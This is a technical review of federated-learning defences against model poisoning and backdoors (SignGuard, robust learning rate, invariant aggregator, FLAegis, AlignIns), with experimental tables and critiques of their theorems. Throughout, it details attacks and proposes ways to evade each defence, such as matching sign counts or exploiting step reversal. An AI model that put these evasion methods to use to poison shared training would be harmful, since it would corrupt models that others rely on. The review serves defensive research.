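The Little Is Enough vector is unusually similar to honest updates, so a clustering algorithm that also used cosine similarity or distance could in principle separate it for being too similar. However, Xu and colleagues warn that these extra features are unreliable against the strongest attacks and sometimes made SignGuard's decisions worse, so the default version uses only sign counts.

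### The original experiment

In the main experiment, from 2021, 10 of the 50 clients were malicious, and each client held a random share of the same data. The researchers trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and a recurrent network on AG-News, a set of news articles on four topics. Each client sent one gradient per round.

Besides known attacks, they tested one of their own, ByzMean, which makes the plain average of all updates equal any vector the attacker chooses. Half of the attackers send the chosen vector itself. The others send whatever is needed to bring the average to that vector. With five attackers in each half and a Little Is Enough vector as the target, the second half send approximately

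m = μ − 9 · z · σ

where μ and σ are again the honest means and standard deviations. With z = 0.3, this vector is about 2.7 times as long as an honest update in the worked example, just short enough to pass SignGuard's upper limit. All of its entries are negative, so the sign count catches it.

The table gives the accuracies in percent for CIFAR-10:

| Aggregation rule | No attack | Flipped signs | Little Is Enough | Min-Max | Min-Sum | ByzMean |
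|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 93.16 | 79.63 | 55.86 | 23.84 | 18.17 | 17.18 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 74.18 | 70.75 | 27.35 | 20.46 | 22.74 | 23.47 |
| Multi-Krum | 93.14 | 92.36 | 42.58 | 21.17 | 38.24 | 50.41 |
| Bulyan | 92.78 | 90.12 | 74.52 | 29.87 | 37.79 | 81.33 |
| SignGuard | 93.03 | 88.61 | 92.93 | 92.56 | 92.47 | 92.46 |
| SignGuard-Sim | 93.19 | 92.48 | 92.62 | 92.63 | 92.75 | 92.26 |
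| SignGuard-Dist | 92.76 | 91.69 | 92.36 | 92.82 | 92.93 | 92.42 |

Under Little Is Enough, Multi-Krum fell from 93.14% to 42.58%, even though the researchers had supplied the exact number of malicious clients. SignGuard stayed at 92.93% without that information. The other datasets show the same pattern. On AG-News, Multi-Krum reached 72.98% under this attack, while SignGuard reached 89.26%, about the same as plain averaging without an attack.

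These figures are the best accuracy each model reached at any time during training, so they would not show a collapse in later rounds. The choice of attacks also favoured a defence that counts signs. For Min-Max and Min-Sum, Xu and colleagues tested only the version that shifts every entry downwards by a multiple of its standard deviation, which changes the sign counts the most, and not the one that reverses the mean. Their attackers knew all honest updates, but none designed an attack to evade SignGuard, which the paper leaves to future work.

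Against the sign-flipping attack, plain SignGuard was less accurate than Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10 (88.61% compared with 92.36%). Multi-Krum also did slightly better than all three versions of SignGuard on AG-News.

Xu and colleagues then removed parts of SignGuard-Sim to see which ones mattered. Clustering without norm control reached only 25.29% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when attackers reversed their updates and made them 100 times as long. With either norm limits or clipping added, accuracy was above 92% against random vectors, reversed updates and Little Is Enough. Using both gave no further gain. Clustering therefore needs a limit on update length, as in ClippedClustering.

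In another test, the attackers chose an attack at random for each pass through the data. SignGuard's accuracy stayed close to that of undefended training without attackers, while the other defences' accuracy fluctuated widely. Because SignGuard evaluates each round separately, attackers gain nothing from having behaved differently in earlier rounds.

### How many honest clients the filter rejects

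Xu and colleagues also recorded how often the server accepted honest and malicious updates during the CIFAR-10 training. The table gives the percentages accepted:

| Attack | SignGuard, honest | SignGuard, malicious | Sim, honest | Sim, malicious | Dist, honest | Dist, malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped signs | 68.7 | 39.1 | 76.4 | 9.8 | 75.7 | 24.4 |
| Little Is Enough | 95.3 | 0 | 77.3 | 0 | 91.5 | 0 |
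| Min-Max | 96.5 | 0 | 78.7 | 0.03 | 91.1 | 0.09 |
| Min-Sum | 96.4 | 0 | 77.5 | 0 | 91.1 | 0 |
| ByzMean | 96.3 | 0 | 77.9 | 0 | 92.7 | 0.03 |

Plain SignGuard separates honest from malicious updates almost perfectly when an attack changes the sign counts. But when the attackers flip every sign, it accepts 39% of malicious updates and rejects 31% of honest ones. The researchers attribute these errors to ResNet-18, whose normal updates have nearly equal shares of positive and negative entries, so flipping every sign barely changes the shares.

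These rates give a rough estimate of the remaining damage. SignGuard accepts 27.5 honest and 3.9 reversed updates on average. If all honest updates were equal, this would give about 75% of the normal step, compared with 60% under plain averaging. SignGuard-Sim accepts 30.6 honest and one reversed update, which would give about 94%, and SignGuard-Dist would give about 85%. The accuracies in the earlier table follow the same order.

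Under the other attacks, the cosine feature leads to more honest clients being rejected. Under Little Is Enough, SignGuard-Sim rejects about nine of the 40 honest clients in every round, compared with about two for plain SignGuard. Accuracy was only 0.3 points lower in this experiment, because every client held a random share of the same data and the remaining 31 could stand in for the nine. If the nine were the only clients with certain kinds of data, the model could not learn from those data in that round.

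The number of malicious updates that pass the filter also enters the convergence theorem in Xu and colleagues' paper. After T rounds with learning rate η,

average of ‖∇F‖² ≤ 2(F₀ − F*)/(ηT) + 2LηΔ + 4c√δ(σ² + κ²) + βκ²/(1 − β)²

Here ∇F is the true gradient, F₀ − F* is the starting loss minus the minimum loss, L bounds the curvature of F, and Δ collects several noise terms. β is the malicious share of clients, and δ is the share of all clients that are malicious and pass the filter. σ² is the noise within a client's batches, κ² measures how much clients' true gradients differ from the overall gradient, and c is a constant that depends on the aggregation.

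More rounds shrink the first term and a smaller learning rate shrinks the second. The third and fourth terms remain, and the fourth would remain even with perfect filtering, because the honest clients' data differ from all clients' data combined. The third term grows with the square root of δ, so even a few malicious updates increase it substantially. If 39% of the updates from the malicious fifth of clients pass the filter, δ is 0.078 and the third term is about 1.1cσ², even when all clients have the same kind of data. If malicious updates that pass make up only 1% of clients, it is still 0.4cσ². The theorem assumes a value of δ and does not show that filtering by sign counts keeps δ small.

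### Heterogeneous data in the original tests

To test clients with different data, Xu and colleagues divided a fraction s of the training images evenly among the clients. They sorted the rest by class, split them into single-class blocks, and gave each client two blocks. They ran these tests on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with s = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, using only SignGuard-Sim, one of their three versions.

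SignGuard-Sim was the most accurate defence at all three levels. The trimmed mean and Multi-Krum failed under Little Is Enough and ByzMean. Bulyan did well on Fashion-MNIST but not under Little Is Enough on CIFAR-10.

Even the most uneven of these splits was fairly mild. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so each of the 50 clients held 1,000. With s = 0.3, 300 of these were sampled evenly, about 30 from each class, whereas clients in Li and colleagues' uneven split lacked some classes. Xu and colleagues do not report acceptance rates for the uneven splits, so it is unclear whether SignGuard-Sim rejected more honest clients than on even data, where it rejected about a fifth, or whether it mostly rejected those with unusual data.

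### ScaleSign: an attack with normal sign counts

Sign counts weight every entry equally, regardless of size, so an attacker can match the counts of honest updates by flipping the signs of entries that hardly affect the update's direction. Suppose 40% of a malicious update's entries are positive, compared with 50% in honest updates, and the sizes of the entries follow a normal distribution. Flipping the one-sixth of negative entries closest to zero raises the positive share to 50%. This leaves the norm unchanged and turns the update by only about four degrees.

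A small change to Little Is Enough would also work. The attackers agree on a random pattern of pluses and minuses, half of each, and shift each entry up or down to match it instead of always down. In the worked example with z = 0.3, the malicious update's norm and its angle to the true mean do not change, but half of its entries are positive. All attackers still share one deviation and can keep it from round to round. Xu and colleagues did not test this version, and a random pattern may harm a network more or less than a uniform shift. PoisonedFL relies on a random pattern of this kind.

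Yang, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced model poisoning attack and multi-strategy defense in federated learning*, designed an attack called ScaleSign to defeat SignGuard and rules based on cosine similarity or distance. It first scales the malicious update to raise its cosine similarity with honest ones, then adjusts its signs. Both steps change the update's norm as little as possible. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Wall Street*, a survey of attacks on financial AI, explain that the second step matches the numbers of positive, zero and negative entries to those of a reference honest update. They estimate that the computation is proportional to d log d for d parameters. Sorting the entries takes that much computation, which would fit a method that changes the smallest entries first.

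Yang and colleagues prove that ScaleSign's updates have a higher cosine similarity than honest updates. Updates with high similarity can still do harm, as the Little Is Enough vector did.

ScaleSign's reported success rate against SignGuard is up to 98.23%, a figure that Zeng and colleagues attribute to CIFAR-10. The ScaleSign abstract does not define success, but the rate is probably the share of malicious updates that SignGuard accepted rather than the share of accuracy lost. A model that guesses at random still classifies 10% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so even a complete collapse from 93% would remove only 89% of the accuracy. Measured by accepted updates, Xu and colleagues' flipped signs succeeded 39% of the time. Since 98.23% is the best result among several settings, ScaleSign's usual rate may be lower.

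The same paper proposes a defence, MSGuard, that combines cosine similarity and sign counts with a spectral method. Spectral methods look at all updates together and find the directions in which they differ most. An error that many attackers share can stand out this way even if each malicious update looks normal by itself. Under ScaleSign, MSGuard's accuracy was up to 41.78% higher than SignGuard's. If this means percentage points, SignGuard's accuracy in that setting was at most 58%, since MSGuard's cannot exceed 100%. If it means a relative gain, SignGuard's was at most about 71%. (Zeng and colleagues describe the 41.78% as the attack's advantage over other attacks, which contradicts the abstract.)

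As with EnCAgg's projection, attackers could avoid a spectral check by choosing a smaller shift, though the attack would then progress more slowly. Zeng and colleagues recommend that banks watch for changes in sign distributions across rounds to catch ScaleSign, but these distributions may not change if the attack reproduces honest sign counts in every round.

### A second test of SignGuard on handwriting

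SignGuard has also done poorly against attacks that were not designed for it. *FLAegis* (Mármol Campos, González-Vidal and colleagues, 2025) compared it with its own defence and two others on FEMNIST. The test ran for 50 rounds with 50 writers as clients, each with on average 47 of the 62 letters and digits. In each round, every client trained for one full pass through its data, so its update was the sum of many training steps. Up to 40% of clients were malicious, and these were chosen at random again each round.

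The researchers measured detection accuracy, the share of clients, honest and malicious, that the server classified correctly. SignGuard's accuracy stayed between 0.85 and 0.9 against wrong labels and against the STATOPT attack, which pushes every parameter the wrong way by the same amount. Under Little Is Enough, it stayed at 0.85 with up to 20% malicious clients and fell to 0.6 with more. Under Min-Max and Min-Sum, it fell to 0.64.

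With 40% malicious clients, a server that accepted every client would have a detection accuracy of 0.6, because it would classify only the honest ones correctly. SignGuard did hardly better than this. When nobody attacked, SignGuard's accuracy was about 0.85, which means it rejected roughly 15% of the honest clients.

Mármol Campos and colleagues partly blame the original evaluation, which they say used evenly distributed data. Xu and colleagues did test uneven data, but only with SignGuard-Sim. The FLAegis comparison apparently used plain SignGuard, which lacks the cosine feature.

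Another possible reason is the rule that the largest cluster wins. Attackers who all send the same vector always fall into one cluster, while writers with different handwriting may split into several. If a share a of all clients sends identical updates, these form the largest cluster whenever the largest honest cluster contains less than

a / (1 − a)

of the honest clients. With 20% malicious clients, this limit is 25%, so the honest clients would have to be very scattered. With 30% it is 43%, and with 40% it is 67%. Suppose 20 of 50 clients are malicious and the 30 honest ones split into clusters of 18 and 12. The server then keeps the 20 identical updates and rejects every honest client. This would explain why SignGuard coped with Little Is Enough up to 20% and then failed, although a larger malicious share permits a larger z and therefore a more visible change in signs. It does not explain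 every result, since SignGuard withstood STATOPT, in which the attackers can also send identical updates.

FLAegis compares clients by their parameter values instead of their sign counts. It divides the range of values into 45 bands, replaces each value with a symbol for its band, and computes the cosine similarity between clients' symbol sequences. If a clustering algorithm finds more than one group, the server splits the clients into two and discards the smaller group. The server then estimates the distribution of clients' values for each parameter and uses the most common value instead of the average, to limit the effect of any remaining attackers.

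This method detected every attacker under Little Is Enough, STATOPT and wrong labels. Final accuracy was about 83% under most attacks, compared with 84.5% for plain averaging without an attack. The last step accounts for much of this accuracy, since using it without any filter kept accuracy at 78% or higher under Little Is Enough, Min-Max and Min-Sum.

FLAegis misjudged many clients when few or none were malicious. With no attackers, it rejected 18 to 24% of the honest clients, more than SignGuard did. When 10% of clients were malicious and used the Min-Max attack, it classified 73% of clients correctly, whereas accepting every client would have scored 90%.

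The attackers in this comparison did not know the aggregation rule, so FLAegis has not yet been tested against an attack designed to defeat it. The hardest attack for FLAegis was the mimic attack, in which all malicious clients copy the update of one honest client with unusual data. The copies have an honest client's norm, angle and sign counts, so a filter that rejects them must also reject the client they copied. With 40% of clients malicious, FLAegis reached 81.5% accuracy under this attack. When the researchers replaced its last step with a plain average, accuracy fell to 59.2%, because the copies that passed the filter gave the copied client's data far too much weight.

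## Robust learning rate, invariant aggregation and AlignIns: sign agreement against backdoors

SignGuard's original tests used untargeted attacks. A backdoor attacker wants the model to stay accurate on ordinary inputs so that the operator doesn't notice a problem and discard it. The attacker's clients must therefore teach the model mostly the same things as honest clients do, so their updates look much like honest ones. The robust learning rate, the invariant aggregator and AlignIns look for the remaining difference by checking how well the clients' signs agree on each parameter, whereas SignGuard counts signs over the whole update.

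### Why a backdoor update looks honest

In a typical attack, malicious clients add a small trigger pattern to some of their images, relabel those images, and train on them together with clean ones. Most of the resulting update improves the model on ordinary images, and this part largely determines the update's norm and angle. The part that plants the backdoor is small by comparison.

Wang, Koyejo and colleagues (2024), in *Invariant Aggregator for Defending against Federated Backdoor Attacks*, explain why a small part can be enough. Many parameters of a trained network can change without affecting its accuracy on ordinary data, which researchers call a flat loss landscape. Honest clients have almost no gradient for these parameters, so they do not resist a change. If one of 20 equally sized clients is malicious and no honest entry for some parameter exceeds 0.001 in magnitude, the attacker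 can control the parameter's direction under plain averaging with an entry just above 19 × 0.001 = 0.019.

Wang and colleagues compared one malicious gradient with one honest gradient in a network of about 11.7 million parameters. Only 747 of the malicious entries were larger than 0.01 in absolute value. When the researchers kept the 1,000 largest malicious entries and replaced the rest with the honest client's values, the cosine similarity of the two gradients rose to 0.983, an angle of about 11 degrees, while the attack's progress slowed by only 3.85%. This is a single pair of gradients, but honest updates often lie much more than 11 degrees apart, so a filter that rejected the modified update would also reject many honest clients. An attacker who cannot see honest updates could compute a substitute for them from clean data.

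The edge-case attack uses backdoor inputs that almost never occur in honest clients' data. Honest clients then measure no error on these inputs, so their updates don't counteract the backdoor.

FLTrust, which weights each update by its cosine similarity to the server's own, has the same difficulty. Wang and colleagues consider an honest client whose update matches the server's and an attacker who opposes it on only one parameter. They find numerically that the attacker can control this parameter if the honest entry is at most 0.31 of the update's norm. The exact limit is one third. If the honest entry is a share c of the norm, the attacker's entry after trust weighting can reach (1 − c)/2, which exceeds c when c is below 1/3. With four such honest clients for every attacker, the limit is one ninth. A typical entry in an update with a million entries is about a thousandth of the norm, well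 below both limits. In Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, an edge-case backdoor worked 57% of the time under FLTrust, although FLTrust had withstood scaled-up backdoors in its original tests.

### Reversing the step where clients disagree

Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel (2021), in *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate*, extend the majority vote on signs. The server averages the updates as usual but chooses the direction of the step separately for each parameter j:

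step size = η if |Σ_k sign(u_kj)| ≥ t, and −η otherwise

Here u_kj is client k's entry for the parameter and t is a threshold. Suppose ten clients take part and t is 4. If they split 8 to 2 on the sign, the signs add up to 6 or −6, and the server takes the normal step. A 7 to 3 split just reaches the threshold. With a 6 to 4 split, the sum is 2 or −2, so the server moves the parameter against the average, even if all ten clients are honest and the majority is right.

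The reversal is meant for parameters that matter to the backdoor but not to the main task. If eight honest clients split evenly on such a parameter and two attackers both vote plus, the result is 6 to 4. The server then moves the parameter in the opposite direction to the attackers' vote, which increases the model's error on the backdoor task.

For this to work, t must be larger than the number of attackers, a. The full version of the paper (2020) allows any threshold from a + 1 to n − a, where n is the number of clients, but the upper limit should be n − 2a. If all honest clients agree and all attackers oppose them, the signs add up to n − 2a, so with a higher threshold the attackers could reverse a step that every honest client supports. With three attackers among ten clients, t should be at most 4, but the paper allows up to 7.

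In the main experiments, 10% of clients were malicious. They marked half of their images of one class with a plus sign, relabelled them as a target class, and did not scale up their updates. Backdoor accuracy is the share of marked test images that the model assigns to the target class. All figures are percentages.

| Data | Average, backdoor | Average, ordinary accuracy | Robust learning rate, backdoor | Robust learning rate, ordinary accuracy |
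|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, even | 100 | 93.4 | 0 | 92.9 |
| EMNIST digits, split by writer | 99.3 | 98.5 | 3.4 | 94.8 |
| CIFAR-10, even | 88.6 | 79.4 | 9.0 | 77.5 |
| CIFAR-10, even, trigger divided among attackers | 61.7 | 76.6 | 8.5 | 71.8 |

On CIFAR-10, the undefended model put 6 to 7% of marked images in the attacker's class even without an attack, so 9.0% is close to complete protection. On Fashion-MNIST, the backdoor worked at least 99.5% of the time against clipping with added noise, the coordinate-wise median, FoolsGold and the plain sign vote. On the digits, the median lowered backdoor accuracy to 82.3%, but it stayed at or above 98% under the other three rules.

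The attackers in this design are still at a disadvantage because they do not see honest updates or try to match other clients' signs. The appendix also reports, without explanation, that a backdoor triggered by a copyright logo worked on 98.7% of marked Fashion-MNIST images despite the robust learning rate, but on none when the researchers added a tiny amount of noise. This may be a misprint or an unstable run.

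### Choosing the threshold

Ozdayi and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold t is hard to choose. On the EMNIST digits, the server drew about 33 of 3,383 writers per round, about three of them malicious. With t set to 7, at least 20 of 33 clients had to agree on the sign of an update for a normal step.

The robust learning rate slows training, so the researchers also tried switching it on late. On Fashion-MNIST, they trained with plain averaging until ordinary accuracy passed 93%, in round 41. By then the backdoor worked every time. By round 124, the robust learning rate had removed it completely, with ordinary accuracy at 93.1%. On the digits, a late switch with t = 7 lowered backdoor accuracy from 99% to 2%, but it rose again to 45% by round 500. With t = 8, backdoor accuracy ended at 1.4%. The signs of 33 clients cannot add up to 8, so raising t from 7 to 8 meant that 21 clients had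 to agree instead of 20.

Higher thresholds reduce accuracy. With 40 clients and evenly distributed Fashion-MNIST data, the researchers raised the threshold t to 12, 16 and 20 for malicious shares of 20, 30 and 40%. The backdoor never worked, but ordinary accuracy fell to 89.6, 86.6 and 82.5%, compared with about 93% under plain averaging. On the digit data with 20% malicious clients, t was 17, and ordinary accuracy fell from 97.9 to 90.7% even though the researchers applied the rule only in the last 50 rounds.

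The arithmetic of the vote explains much of this. Close to convergence, the signs of honest clients are nearly random. With ten honest clients and fully random signs, a threshold of 4 reverses the updates to 66% of parameters. If each client instead has a 60% chance of sending the right sign, the threshold still reverses 56%. In that case, if all entries have the same size, the reversals reduce the average progress on a parameter by 28%, because a 6 to 4 majority is more often right than wrong.

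The paper's convergence theorem does not cover these cases, because it assumes that agreement on a parameter falls below the threshold with probability less than 25%. To meet this assumption with ten honest clients and t = 4, each client would have to get the sign right about three quarters of the time.

### How attackers could use the reversal

Reversing steps can also help attackers who want to lower general accuracy. Suppose eight honest clients split 6 to 2 and two attackers join the minority. A majority vote would still give the right result, 6 to 4, but the robust learning rate reverses it. Ozdayi and colleagues tested only backdoors. Wang and colleagues make a related criticism. In their example, an attacker sends −0.1, but the average is still positive, at 0.5. If agreement is low, the server changes the step to −0.5, which is the direction the attacker wanted.

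A backdoor attacker might exploit the reversal by sending the opposite of the desired change. Ozdayi and colleagues argue that this fails, and report backdoor accuracies of 0.7% on Fashion-MNIST and 3% on the digits for attackers who reverse the sign of their error function. However, these attackers trained their models to be as wrong as possible, which produced huge updates that the server had to clip and that probably had little to do with the backdoor.

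More careful attackers could train normally and flip the signs of only the entries on which honest clients disagree. Suppose four honest clients send 0.1, four send −0.1, and two attackers who want the parameter to rise send −0.3. The average is −0.06, but the 6 to 4 split is below the agreement threshold, so the server reverses the step to +0.06. The attackers would have to predict which parameters fall below the threshold, but the rule is already based on the assumption that honest clients disagree on the parameters a backdoor needs.

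### Zeroing weak agreement and trimming the rest

Wang and colleagues' invariant aggregator leaves a parameter unchanged if the clients disagree about it. The server computes the agreement for each parameter,

|Σ_k sign(u_kj)| / n

and sets the parameter's step to zero if this is below a threshold τ. For the other parameters, it takes the trimmed mean, discarding a share α of the values at each end. Wang and colleagues call the first part an AND-mask, after a technique that Parascandolo and colleagues developed to find patterns that hold across different datasets.

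Neither part is enough alone. In the following example, two of the ten clients are attackers who want to lower the parameter. The threshold τ is 0.3, and the trimmed mean removes the two highest and two lowest values. The last three columns give the resulting step.

| Honest entries | Malicious entries | Mask with plain average | Trimmed mean only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight of 0.1 | Two of −1 | −0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
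| Four of 0.1, four of −0.1 | Two of −0.3 | 0 | −0.03 | 0 |

In the first row, the clients agree well enough to pass the mask, but the two large malicious entries outweigh the honest majority in the average unless trimming removes them. In the second row, the honest clients have no common direction. Trimming removes the two malicious values and two honest positive ones, which leaves four negative values and two positive ones, so the parameter still moves the way the attackers want. The mask prevents this because a 6 to 4 split gives an agreement of only 0.2.

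Setting a step to zero also loses less progress than reversing it. In the earlier calculation, where each of ten honest clients has a 60% chance of sending the right sign, zeroing reduces average progress by 14%, half as much as reversing. Zeroing also makes the flipped backdoor entry from the previous example useless.

Wang and colleagues try to express the benefit in a theorem about the probability that a parameter moves the wrong way. The counting argument behind it is sound. With 20 clients, four of them malicious, α = 0.25 and τ = 0.5, at least 12 of the 16 honest clients would have to send the wrong sign before the combined rule followed the attackers, whereas two could be enough for the trimmed mean alone. But the probability formula adds powers such as (1 − p)^15 + (1 − p)^16, where p is an honest client's chance of sending the wrong sign, and leaves out the number of ways the errors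 can occur. If p is zero, the result is 2, which is impossible for a probability.

The protection depends on how consistently honest clients agree on each parameter's sign. The main CIFAR-10 experiment used 20 clients per round and τ = 0.2, so about 13 clients had to agree. Suppose four of the 20 are attackers who always send the wrong sign, and each honest client sends the right one 54% of the time, as in the worked example for Little Is Enough. A binomial calculation then gives a 28% chance that the parameter passes the mask in the attackers' direction and a 2% chance that it passes in the right one. A backdoor attacker would not oppose honest clients on every parameter, because this would ruin the main task, but the mask is less of an obstacle to an untargeted attacker.

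### Edge-case backdoors in images, tweets and emails

Wang and colleagues tested the invariant aggregator with 100 clients whose data differed. In the CIFAR-10 and phishing-email tasks, 20% of clients were malicious and 20 clients were drawn per round. In the Twitter task, which classifies the sentiment of tweets, 10% were malicious and 15 clients were drawn per round. In the phishing task, attackers changed one rarely used reputation score from 0 to 0.2 and labelled the emails as harmless. The table gives percentages under the edge-case attack, averaged over three runs. Ordinary accuracy in the phishing task was 99.9% for every rule.

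| Aggregation rule | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CIFAR-10, backdoor | Twitter, accuracy | Twitter, backdoor | Phishing, backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, no attack | 71.8 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 9.5 | 0.0 |
| Average | 67.9 | 71.7 | 72.2 | 44.0 | 99.9 |
| Trimmed mean | 68.7 | 51.2 | 72.8 | 64.0 | 99.9 |
| signSGD with majority vote | 30.1 | 0.0 | 61.0 | 75.1 | 66.7 |
| FLTrust | 67.1 | 57.4 | 69.1 | 47.3 | 33.3 |
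| Robust learning rate | 65.9 | 45.0 | 63.9 | 44.7 | 99.9 |
| Invariant aggregator | 67.7 | 0.1 | 68.7 | 29.6 | 0.0 |

The invariant aggregator stopped the backdoor on CIFAR-10 and in the phishing task, and was only slightly less accurate than plain averaging under attack. On Twitter, it lowered backdoor accuracy by 14 points, but backdoor accuracy was still three times as high as without an attack. (The paper's text gives a reduction of 41.7% for Twitter, which does not match its own results.) Wang and colleagues suspect that clients agree on few patterns in this task because sentiment depends on whole sentences. The robust learning rate did much worse here than in its original tests, though the edge-case attack is harder to stop than a plus sign in the corner of an image.

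The ablation supports combining the two parts. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked 65.5% of the time with the mask alone and 51.2% with the trimmed mean alone. In the phishing task, it worked 99.9% of the time with either part alone. On Twitter, the mask alone (49.3%) was slightly worse than plain averaging.

Without an attack, the invariant aggregator reached about 69% accuracy on CIFAR-10, three points less than averaging, and 69% on Twitter, four points less. The researchers varied how much the clients' data differed by drawing each client's class proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, in which a smaller parameter gives more uneven proportions. As the parameter fell from 1.0 to 0.5 to 0.2, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 69.6% to 67.7% to 63.2%, while the backdoor worked at most 0.1% of the time. The paper does not report results for plain averaging at these settings, so it is unknown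 how much of this loss the aggregator caused.

Wang and colleagues also tested attackers who know the rule and enlarge their entries for the parameters that pass the mask, so that the masked update is as long as the whole update would have been. The backdoor then worked 1.3% of the time on CIFAR-10, or 4.9% if the attackers also colluded. On the Twitter data it worked about 33% of the time in both cases. The trimmed mean is well suited to countering this attack because it discards unusually large entries. An attack on the vote itself would be a more informative test. Attackers could look for parameters where most honest clients' updates happen to have the sign the backdoor needs, and concentrate on those.

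### AlignIns: filtering clients by two measures of alignment

The robust learning rate and the invariant aggregator change the step for individual parameters and keep every client. AlignIns, which Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025) introduced in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection*, instead uses signs to decide which clients to reject. (These are not the researchers who developed SignGuard.) In each round, the server takes five steps:

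1. It computes the cosine similarity between each client's update and the current model, treating the model's parameters as one long vector.
2. For each parameter, it finds the sign that most clients sent. Together, these signs form the principal sign vector.
3. It takes the 30% of entries that are largest in each update and calculates what share of them have the principal sign.
4. It rejects every client whose cosine or share of matching signs lies more than one standard deviation from the median.
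5. It shortens the accepted updates to their median norm where necessary and averages them.

The comparison in step 1 is unusual because the server uses the model's parameters only as a common reference, not as an estimate of the direction training should take. The assumption is that attackers with the same backdoor have similar cosines, which differ from those of honest clients.

Step 3 prevents attackers from disguising an update by flipping the signs of entries close to zero, as they can against SignGuard. AlignIns ignores small entries and checks whether each large one has the same sign as most clients' entries for that parameter (the principal sign). Suppose an update's three largest entries are 0.9, −0.8 and 0.7, and the principal signs for these parameters are plus, minus and minus. Two of the three match, so the client's share of matching signs is 0.67.

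The score in step 4 is

score = (x − median) / σ

where x is the client's value and σ is the standard deviation over all clients. The server rejects scores above 1 and below −1, so it also rejects clients that agree with the majority unusually well. Honest clients have different data and random batches, and some of their large entries always go against the majority. A client that matches it perfectly has probably copied the signs. Suppose eight honest clients have shares between 0.60 and 0.66, and two attackers have 0.80. The median is about 0.635 and σ is 0.07, so the attackers' score is 2.4 and the server rejects them, while no honest client's score is beyond ±0.5.

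Without attackers, the same rule is stricter towards honest clients. If the eight shares are 0.60, 0.61, 0.62, 0.63, 0.63, 0.64, 0.65 and 0.66, σ shrinks to about 0.019, and the server rejects four of the eight. If both measures followed independent normal distributions, the server would reject a little over half the honest clients in every attack-free round.

### AlignIns on even and uneven data

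In the main experiments, four of 20 clients were malicious and marked half of their data with a plus sign. For the uneven split, Xu, Zhang and Hu used the same method as Wang and colleagues, with a parameter of 0.5. The clean accuracies in the table come from training without an attack. All figures are percentages.

| Data | Clean, average | Clean, robust learning rate | Clean, AlignIns | Backdoor, average | Backdoor, robust learning rate | Backdoor, AlignIns |
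|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, even | 89.47 | 79.16 | 88.64 | 67.61 | 2.00 | 2.21 |
| CIFAR-10, uneven | 85.05 | 59.87 | 83.77 | 86.33 | 0.94 | 1.70 |
| CIFAR-100, even | 64.29 | 44.34 | 63.45 | 99.54 | 99.85 | 0.71 |
| CIFAR-100, uneven | 63.33 | 35.83 | 59.18 | 99.63 | 98.94 | 0.54 |

AlignIns stopped the backdoor in all four settings. It lost about one point of clean accuracy in three of them and four points on uneven CIFAR-100. If it rejected as many honest clients as the calculation above suggests, the remaining honest clients mostly made up for their absence. It was similarly effective when the attackers divided the trigger among themselves, and against Neurotoxin, which avoids the parameters that changed most in the previous round.

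The robust learning rate protected models trained on CIFAR-10 from the backdoor but lost 10 points of clean accuracy on even data and 25 on uneven data. On CIFAR-100, it lost even more accuracy and did not stop the backdoor. In its original paper, where a tenth of the clients were malicious and the threshold was lower, it lost only about two points on even CIFAR-10 data. Xu, Zhang and Hu also measured how often each model classified marked images correctly. They report that the robust learning rate trailed AlignIns by 49.74 points on even CIFAR-10 data, but this figure comes from a wrong average in their table. The individual results average 75%, about ten points behind AlignIns.

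In a test of AlignIns with 100 clients, where the server drew 20 per round, the backdoor worked 0.92% of the time on even CIFAR-10 data and 1.90% on uneven data. Ordinary accuracy was 85.0% and 79.5%, compared with 56.8% and 41.6% for the robust learning rate. In another test, where attackers optimised the trigger, AlignIns kept backdoor accuracy at 2.9% on even data and 5.2% on data more uneven than in the main tests, compared with 86% and 93% under the robust learning rate. AlignIns also performed about as well as SignGuard against ByzMean, the untargeted attack from SignGuard's original paper.

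### Which parts of AlignIns do the work

On even data, either measure of alignment was enough alone, with backdoor accuracies of 2.9% for matching signs and 3.8% for the cosine. On uneven CIFAR-10 data, both failed alone:

| Parts used | Backdoor accuracy, uneven CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|
| Matching signs only | 94.07 |
| Cosine only | 77.58 |
| Both, without clipping | 47.04 |
| Both, with clipping | 1.70 |

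The last step, clipping, made the largest difference, even though the attackers in this test did not scale up their updates. Xu, Zhang and Hu argue that magnitude checks do not work against stealthy backdoors, and they added clipping mainly to stop attackers who do scale. The two filters must have let through enough malicious updates to plant the backdoor about half of the time, and clipping then weakened those updates. The comparison does not include clipping alone, so it does not show how much the filters add.

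The other settings also matter on uneven data. Without clipping, backdoor accuracy was 47% when using the largest 30% of entries, 78% with 50%, and 62% with 70%. The order is irregular, so part of these differences may be chance. Widening the acceptance range to two standard deviations for both measures gave a backdoor accuracy of 57%. Against an attack that keeps the malicious model close to the shared one, the wider range gave 81%, compared with 2.3% for the standard range. Halving only the cosine range also made the defense fail, with 64% backdoor accuracy, perhaps because the server then rejected more honest clients than attackers. On CIFAR-100, none of these range changes made much difference.

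### What the theory guarantees

Xu, Zhang and Hu also derive a limit on the distance between AlignIns's result and the average of all honest updates. If m of n clients are malicious and m < n/(3 + ε) for some positive ε, then

expected squared distance ≤ (1 + m/(n − 2m)) · [ (2/ε + 1)(2ν + ζ) + 8c² ]

Here ν is the noise within honest clients' batches, ζ measures how much their data differ, and c is the clipping length. The limit grows with ζ, which agrees with the experiments.

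However, the guarantee reveals little about the filters, because clipping alone can meet it. With four malicious clients among 20, the c² term in the bound is already 10.7c². The server's result is never longer than c. If the honest average is no longer than c either, the two are at most 2c apart, so the squared distance between them is at most 4c², whichever clients the server accepts.

The theorem also requires the server to accept at least n − 2m clients. Without attackers (m = 0), the server must accept every client, but a range of one standard deviation around the median almost always excludes at least one. The researchers state that the range must be large enough, yet on uneven CIFAR-10 data the defence worked with one standard deviation and failed with two.

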